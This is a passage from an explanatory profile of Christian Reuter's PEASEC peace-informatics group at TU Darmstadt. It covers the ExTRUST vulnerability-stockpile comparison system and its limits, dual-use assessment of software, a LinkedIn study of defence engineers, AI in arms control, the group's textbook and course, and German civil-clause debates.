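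In a 2024 lecture, Reuter said ExTRUST was limited to about ten states, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of states. For 500 flaws per state, Reinhold and colleagues put the running time at 31 minutes with five states and 134 minutes with ten, a little over four times as long. Doubling the flaws to 1,000 with five states raises it only to 49 minutes. These figures are estimates, because the test computation was the same size as ExTRUST's but did not compare any stockpiles. A running time of two hours is no obstacle for diplomats, and arms control treaties with active mutual checks usually involve fewer than ten states.

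More states could join if they handed the computation to a few neutral institutions, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out inspections under the Iran nuclear deal. But the states would then have to trust these institutions not to collude, and ExTRUST was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

ExTRUST can match a flaw that two teams found independently only if they describe it identically, down to the name of the function. If one team blames the function that reads a file and the other blames the function that stores it, ExTRUST finds no match. The researchers accept missed matches because a false match would do more to discourage states from using the system. They left it to future work to test whether security experts produce the same descriptions.

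ExTRUST would remove only a small part of each arsenal if the stockpiles overlap little. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of publicly unknown flaws within a year. Their data came from one collection, and the stockpiles of two large intelligence agencies may overlap more because the agencies search the same popular products.

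In his lecture, Reuter stated the second premise more strongly than the paper does, saying that a flaw known to several sides is no longer usable because the opponent is prepared for it. That is true only if the opponent knows of the flaw. If the United States and China know of a flaw but Iran does not, either can still use it against Iran. In FIfF's magazine, Reuter and colleagues describe the exploits that ExTRUST finds as known to all parties, but the standard version reports a match as soon as two participants have the same exploit. With five participants, the other three may still be vulnerable. Two states that discover a match could therefore both prefer to keep it secret, and the system does not oblige them to disclose it.

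The design can be adapted to report only flaws known to a minimum number of states, or to certain named states plus others. Requiring that all participants know of a flaw would bring the design closer to Reuter's premise but produce fewer matches.

The cryptography does not check whether a state really has the flaws it enters. A state could submit 500 guesses about flaws in a router its enemy uses widely and learn from the matches which of them another state has. This is much slower than guessing offline, but an intelligence service could repeat it every week. Reinhold and colleagues discuss such probing as a weakness of the blockchain version and regard the confidentiality requirement as fully met in the later one. That version does keep the inputs confidential during the computation, but a state that guesses correctly still learns from the match that another state has the flaw.

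The ExTRUST paper won the 2022 Collaboration Award from CROSSING, a cryptography research centre in Darmstadt, according to the centre's *Arms Control in Cyberspace*. The tasks that the researchers have left for later include a trial between states. ExTRUST shows that secrecy need not prevent governments from comparing stockpiles, which removes one common excuse. Governments may still not want fewer exploits, and Reuter lists the gap between technical security and the political conduct of states among the system's limits.

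### Dual use while the software is still changing

ExTRUST deals with flaws whose military value is obvious, but most software is harder to judge. Reuter and his colleague Thea Riebe want developers to assess dual use throughout development, not just once during project planning.

Software development faces what technology assessors call the Collingridge dilemma. At the planning stage, a team can still change almost anything but has only a vague idea of how people will use the product. After release, the uses are clear, but customers depend on the program and changes are expensive. Software developers are in a better position than the builders of a reactor because they release new versions all the time and can reconsider how the product might be used at each one.

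PEASEC's dashboard for computer emergency teams would be a suitable test. If a later version sorted its social media posts by author and kept a history of each person, a police force could use it to watch activists. Developers who reviewed the new feature could catch this risk, which an assessment of the original plan would have missed. They could then drop the history or delete it after a few days. But such reviews depend on the developers' goodwill and can do little about open-source code that others are free to modify.

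Reuter and colleagues expect assessing dual use to become more important as digital assistants gain access to personal, business and government data, and as robots that could hurt people become more common. They call for evaluation methods during research and development, but some of these methods do not exist yet.

#### Do engineers carry knowledge out of the arms industry?

PEASEC researchers have also tried to measure how knowledge moves between military and civilian work. Such studies usually trace which patents cite one another, but new technologies may not have many patents yet. The researchers therefore used the career network LinkedIn, assuming that engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

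The study covered the profiles of 513 people in research and development who had worked for one of Germany's three largest arms companies by revenue at some time between 2009 and 2019. Together they had held 1,926 jobs.

| Career from 2009 to 2019 | People | Average per person, counted as job changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defence companies only | 257 | 3.24 |
| At least half of jobs in defence, but not all | 154 | 4.02 |
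| Less than half of jobs in defence | 102 | 4.61 |

The researchers concluded that arms industry staff moved to civilian research less often than people who had worked mainly in the civilian sector, and that little knowledge therefore seemed to spill over from defence.

The figures support this only weakly. The averages appear to count jobs, not changes, since 1,926 jobs divided by 513 people is 3.75, the figure given for changes in the whole sample. More importantly, the sample includes only people with at least one defence job. Anyone who held a single job in those ten years therefore counts as "defence only", and nobody can have less than half of their jobs in defence without having had at least three. The rise from 3.24 to 4.61 is therefore partly a result of how the groups are defined. The table could also be read the other way, since half of these engineers had worked in the civilian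 sector too, which isn't obviously a small proportion.

The figures do not separate engineers who left defence from those who entered it. In computing, moves into defence may matter more, because armies adapt so much civilian software. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many of the three companies' employees use LinkedIn, and that studying people's careers without their consent is ethically awkward. They recommend that later studies rely less on personal data and look at particular technologies, companies or projects.

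### Artificial intelligence on both sides

Among dual-use technologies, Reuter has recently spoken most publicly about artificial intelligence. The 2024 textbook describes two effects of AI on arms control. AI automates offensive cyber tools, which leaves less time to identify an attacker before someone responds. It may also help with verification, where inspectors search large amounts of data for a few signs of a violation. Reuter and colleagues called this "uncharted territory" in 2024 and its long-term results "questionable".

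The caution is reasonable. An AI system can search inspection data faster than a person, but only if states hand the data over, and access is the main obstacle in cyberspace. False alarms would be another problem. If a system checked 10,000 harmless servers and wrongly flagged one per cent of them, diplomats would have to deal with 100 false accusations.

AI also affects the reasoning behind ExTRUST, because if several states run similar AI tools on the same popular software, they will probably find more of the same flaws, and ExTRUST would then report more matches. But manufacturers can also use those tools to find and fix the flaws before anyone stockpiles them for long. That might shrink stockpiles faster than any agreement between governments, at least for products that manufacturers still maintain.

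PEASEC's newer work concerns how people use AI. Its project Human-AI Collaboration for Cybersecurity (HAICC) develops methods for expert tasks, starting from the premise that experts who work with AI do not automatically get better results. According to PEASEC, Reuter also co-wrote a report on AI in emergency and crisis management for the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism.

In 2026 the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) held a talk with Reuter on whether artificial intelligence could take over the world. PEASEC's announcement raised the possibility that algorithms might wipe out humanity and described Reuter as seeing many dangers in AI. In an interview with the paper's Sunday edition, he explained that social media algorithms record what users react to and how long they look at it, then favour content that arouses strong emotions. This danger already affects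 most people with a phone. It is much closer to PEASEC's research than a machine takeover is, and researchers can study it with existing users and platforms.

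## PEASEC as the field's institution

In October 2017 the Technical University of Darmstadt made Reuter a full professor of computer science and put him in charge of PEASEC, a new research group. He had studied information systems in Siegen and Dijon, worked as an IT consultant with companies such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom, and written his doctorate on technology that helps organisations work together in a crisis. TU Darmstadt's *New at the Department* (2017) listed social media in conflicts, digital counter-terrorism, safety-critical systems and vulnerable infrastructure among his planned subjects, but not arms control or dual use. Although the list was not meant to be complete, it suggests that Reuter came to peace research from crisis management, which would help explain why his definition of the field includes disasters.

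### A chair in two departments

PEASEC belongs primarily to the Department of Computer Science and secondarily to the Department of Social Sciences and History, so it can teach students in both.

PEASEC's staff lean towards computing. The staff menu on its calendar page *Events for 29. October 2025* (2025) lists 24 people, including Reuter and two people in the office and administration. The menu seems to leave out PEASEC's student assistants, so the whole team is larger. Six people on the menu have a doctorate but no professorship, and all six doctorates are in science or engineering. Titles are only a rough guide to what people work on, and Laura Guntrum, who studied activists and digital violence, graduated with the title usual in the humanities and social sciences.

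Even so, young researchers at PEASEC have to qualify in an existing discipline if they want a career. In October 2026, PEASEC announced that Marc-André Kaufhold had defended his habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship. He defended it in the computer science department, with ten papers on cyber security and human-computer interaction.

Much of the project money also comes from cyber security. For the second edition of the textbook, PEASEC (2024) credited three sources:

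- ATHENE, a national centre for applied cyber security that the federal and Hessian research ministries support;
- CROSSING, the Darmstadt cryptography centre, with money from the German Research Foundation;
- TraCe, a Hessian research centre on political violence, with money from the federal ministry.

Only TraCe focuses mainly on violence. It won a second phase of funding after a positive evaluation, while CROSSING, which supported the work on ExTRUST, has ended. The chair is permanent, but a peace researcher who applies to a cyber security centre has to propose something the centre wants. HAICC, which studies how security experts work with artificial intelligence, is an ATHENE project.

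### The textbook

Reuter edited a German textbook on safety-critical human-computer interaction in 2018. *Information Technology for Peace and Security* followed in English in 2019. Its second edition, published in 2024, has 22 chapters by 31 authors from 14 universities and research institutes. It has a separate part on artificial intelligence and covers the war in Ukraine and the conflict between Israel and Hamas.

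The book starts with political concepts such as the security dilemma, in which states arm because they fear one another. Later chapters apply these concepts to particular technologies. Reuter and colleagues aim for a middle level of abstraction, because computer scientists can do little with grand theories of international relations and peace researchers can do little with highly specialised technical knowledge. For example, a reader should understand why a state keeps an exploit secret but need not be able to write one.

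Reuter wrote or co-wrote 11 of the book's 22 chapters, including both general chapters on arms control and verification, so the book is less of a joint effort than its number of authors suggests. Outsiders contributed much of the specialist knowledge, on subjects such as espionage, darknets, attribution and unmanned weapons.

### Teaching two kinds of student

PEASEC has taught a course with the same title as the book every winter since 2018/19. It takes about three hours a week, alternating between lectures and exercises. Bachelor's and master's students of computer science, IT security and information systems can choose it. Master's students of peace and conflict research, taught jointly by Darmstadt and Goethe University Frankfurt, also take it. Between 50 and 150 students attend the lecture.

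In one exercise, students compare the "walled fortress" and "defence in depth" approaches to security and explain how each relates to resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. A walled fortress has its defences at the outer edge of a network, while defence in depth adds more barriers inside. If a hospital employee opens an infected attachment, the malware is already past the outer defences. It can then spread to the wards, the laboratory and the backups, unless the hospital has separate internal networks, which may confine it to one office. The extra barriers make the hospital more resilient, but its network costs more and its staff have to log in more often.

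This exercise requires no programming, but computer science students have an obvious advantage. Peace research students have the advantage in another exercise, on what the militarisation of cyberspace means and what risks it creates. According to Reuter and colleagues, students often pick the questions that match their knowledge and so act as experts for the others. The teachers found that both groups came to understand and appreciate the other discipline more.

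Students who always pick familiar questions practise explaining only what they already know, and learn the rest by listening. The teachers partly solved this problem during the pandemic by initially drawing groups by lot, since a computer scientist in a mixed group can't easily avoid the politics. The groups worked in online rooms for 60 to 80 minutes before two of them presented their answers.

The written exam is not adjusted for students' specialisations. In it, students discuss case studies, using technical terms and referring to real attacks, treaties or methods. This suits peace researchers, who are used to essays and required reading, so the exercises also prepare computer scientists for the exam. Anyone who presents two answers in class earns a bonus.

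### What students thought of it

In the four winter terms from 2018/19 to 2021/22, on a scale where 1 is best, students gave the lecture overall grades between 1.67 and 1.89 and the exercises between 1.88 and 2.23. They graded the teachers between 1.2 and 1.47. One student praised the combination of book, lecture and exercise because it repeats everything three times.

Some students wanted a "lesser societal and greater technical focus", while another asked for "less cyber". One student found it almost impossible to follow the lecture without having read the book, which the teachers require students to read. There was also some discontent about having an English textbook for a German lecture.

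Computer science students often remarked that this was their first course with no "right or wrong". Reuter and colleagues see this as a sign of learning, but they admit that an introductory course could not fully convey that social scientists also work systematically. The remark is a little worrying because some questions in the field do have right answers. People can reasonably disagree about whether Stuxnet was an act of war, but it did not attack a power station.

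The grades come from 87 questionnaires on the lecture and 98 on the exercises. The course had 50 to 150 students in each of four winters, or 200 to 600 in total, so only about 15 to 44 per cent assessed the lecture. Students who had stopped attending probably did not fill out a questionnaire, and all the students had chosen to take the course.

Above all, students can be satisfied with a course without learning much from it. Reuter and colleagues report neither tests before and after the course nor separate grades for the two groups of students. They could test the claim about mutual understanding by setting the same case at the start and end of term, and comparing students from mixed groups with students who had worked only within their own discipline. It would be much harder to find out whether graduates later write software differently, which is the course's ultimate aim.

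### Too few professors

The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, assessed the country's peace research in July 2019. It judged the political and social sciences very well prepared, but found that technical peace research, in which Germany had once led internationally, was now in a "precarious" position. It recommended that the governments create more senior posts and asked the newer cyber security institutes to take up questions of peace and conflict.

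In *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2020), Reuter, Altmann and colleagues strongly agreed. At the time, only Hamburg and Darmstadt had full professorships in the field, and Aachen had a junior one. Hamburg's began in 2006 as a foundation chair, the first chair in Germany for scientific peace research.

Their best argument is that universities won't solve the problem themselves. When a physics professor retires, the department decides what kind of physicist to appoint next. A peace researcher would spend part of their time on political science, which does little for the physics department, and the political scientists have no reason to give up one of their own posts for a physicist. Both departments may think the university should have such a person and still appoint somebody else. The field is also too small to have many allies on appointment committees.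 Reuter and colleagues therefore wanted permanent outside support for several strong sites, each with several senior posts.

All four authors worked in the field and stood to benefit, so it matters that the Council had reached the same conclusion. But the shortage and the argument about departments don't establish how many professors would be enough. Governments need people who can check whether a warhead is genuine or trace a nerve agent, but a country might also get this expertise from a few large institutes or from abroad.

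Darmstadt has since gained a second professor. Malte Göttsche, one of the four authors, left his junior professorship in Aachen to expand technical peace research in Hesse, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. He now heads natural-science peace research in Darmstadt's physics department. The university is now the kind of site the authors wanted, with more than one senior post. It is less clear that Germany as a whole is better off, since Aachen lost Göttsche.

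### The civil clause

The Council has meanwhile turned to research that serves security more broadly. In a 2025 position paper, it recommends integrating this fragmented field and, according to TU Dresden (2025), questions the strict separation of civilian and military research. At many German universities, that separation is based on a civil clause.

TU Darmstadt adopted its civil clause in 2012, after a discussion that began in 2011 and included all groups at the university. According to TU Darmstadt (2012), then president Hans Jürgen Prömel denied that the clause was a lowest common denominator, and the student union looked forward to seeing how the senate would apply it. The university's ethics commission now checks whether research proposals comply with the clause, according to its website.

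During the original debate, the philosopher Christoph Hubig (2012) argued that committing a university to peaceful aims does not restrict anybody's freedom, because violence limits freedom and peace is therefore a necessary condition of it. The conclusion doesn't follow. Sleep is also necessary for freedom of action, but a law requiring everyone to be in bed by ten would still restrict that freedom. Similarly, if a university forbids an engineer to develop a radar for air defence, the engineer loses a freedom, even if the university has good reasons.

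The engineering academy acatech argues that separating civilian and military research wastes opportunities in fields with several uses, such as artificial intelligence and cyber security. It also argues that separation makes sensitive civilian findings more likely to reach military or other security-critical settings unintentionally or without coordination. That risk is a good reason to check civilian research more carefully, but a university can do so without accepting military contracts.

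On the other side, a statement submitted to the Bundestag, the German parliament, warns that deliberately funding dual-use research could undermine open science, close whole subjects to outsiders and gradually militarise universities. Secrecy would be a particular problem for peace informatics, because rival states would have no reason to trust ExTRUST if PEASEC could not publish how it works.

The dispute came to a vote in November 2026 at the University of Kassel, also in Hesse. The university's civil clause committed research and teaching to exclusively civilian purposes and peaceful aims, but a new draft dropped the explicit reference to the civilian. Zivile Uni Kassel, a staff initiative, objected in *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that the draft would permit cooperation with the arms industry. It said that 82 per cent in a student ballot had voted to keep the clause, and that hundreds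 of employees, including nearly 50 professors, had signed a petition. The senate still voted for a change on 4 November, dpa-AFX reported in *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026).

Supporters of the change had argued that nobody can still clearly separate civilian from military research. Stefan Stache, a member of the senate, replied that armies have always used civilian goods and that the purpose of the research is what counts. This reply works in most cases, since a researcher who improves batteries for cars is not doing military research just because a tank might use them.

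It works less well for arms control. Suppose a defence ministry paid PEASEC to prepare a trial of ExTRUST with another country's military. The aim would be peaceful, but the client, the users and the data would all be military. A clause that requires only peaceful aims would allow the project, but one that also requires civilian purposes might not. Removing the word "civilian" could therefore help some peace research, although it would also allow research by anyone who thinks weapons keep the peace.

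Reuter joined this debate at Darmstadt on 29 October 2025, when he discussed Hiroshima, dual use and the civil clause with the physicists Franz Fujara and Robin Mentel. Almost 200 people attended, according to PEASEC. A Protestant deanery and a local peace group organised the event with the university. According to the programme, TU Darmstadt's *80 years since Hiroshima and the responsibility of science* (2025), individual scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, lost influence as the work progressed. If this is generally true, universities should review projects before they start, as Darmstadt's ethics commission does.

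In February 2026 PEASEC helped to organise an evening on "security-related research" for the university's staff, part of the DenkRaum discussion series. The invitation, TU Darmstadt's *FiF DenkRäume 1.26*, used the Council's broad idea of security, which includes resilience and the protection of nature. The organisers asked who decides which purposes are harmful and what role the civil clause should play now that the security situation has changed, but did not propose an answer.

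Reuter does not seem to have publicly argued for keeping or abolishing the clause. The closest he comes to a position is in the history of IANUS that he co-wrote, which leaves room for military purposes that serve peace. In TU Darmstadt's *Computer science for peace* (2020), an interviewer asked him how to prevent the military misuse of software. He suggested that developers can exclude certain uses from the start or release certain modules only in encrypted form. A university could use both a clause and such design measures, since the clause governs which projects it accepts and the measures limit what others can do with the results.

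### Recognition and the name

Others have recognized PEASEC's work, though often under other names. In 2026 FIfF awarded Guntrum first place in its Weizenbaum prize for her dissertation on how digital technology both helps and endangers activists. FIfF has been interested in such subjects since the 1980s, so the prize is better evidence of the dissertation's quality than of a new field's spread. In the German Informatics Society, Kaufhold and Reuter are the spokesmen of a section called "Usable Safety and Security". The latest edition of *Handbuch Frieden*, a standard work on peace research with about 50 authors, has a chapter on technical peace research, an older and broader name than peace informatics.

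PEASEC researchers wrote the 2022 article and both 2024 textbook chapters with "peace informatics" in their titles. The Leiden lab used the English name earlier, but in a different sense. A research group or course at another university that used the name in Reuter's sense would be better evidence that his concept has spread.

A course would be the easier of the two to set up. Reuter and colleagues think professors in a single discipline could teach one with a textbook like theirs and a few guest experts. Universities could then offer the course despite the shortage of chairs, and it would show whether the course works when taught by people who didn't write the book.
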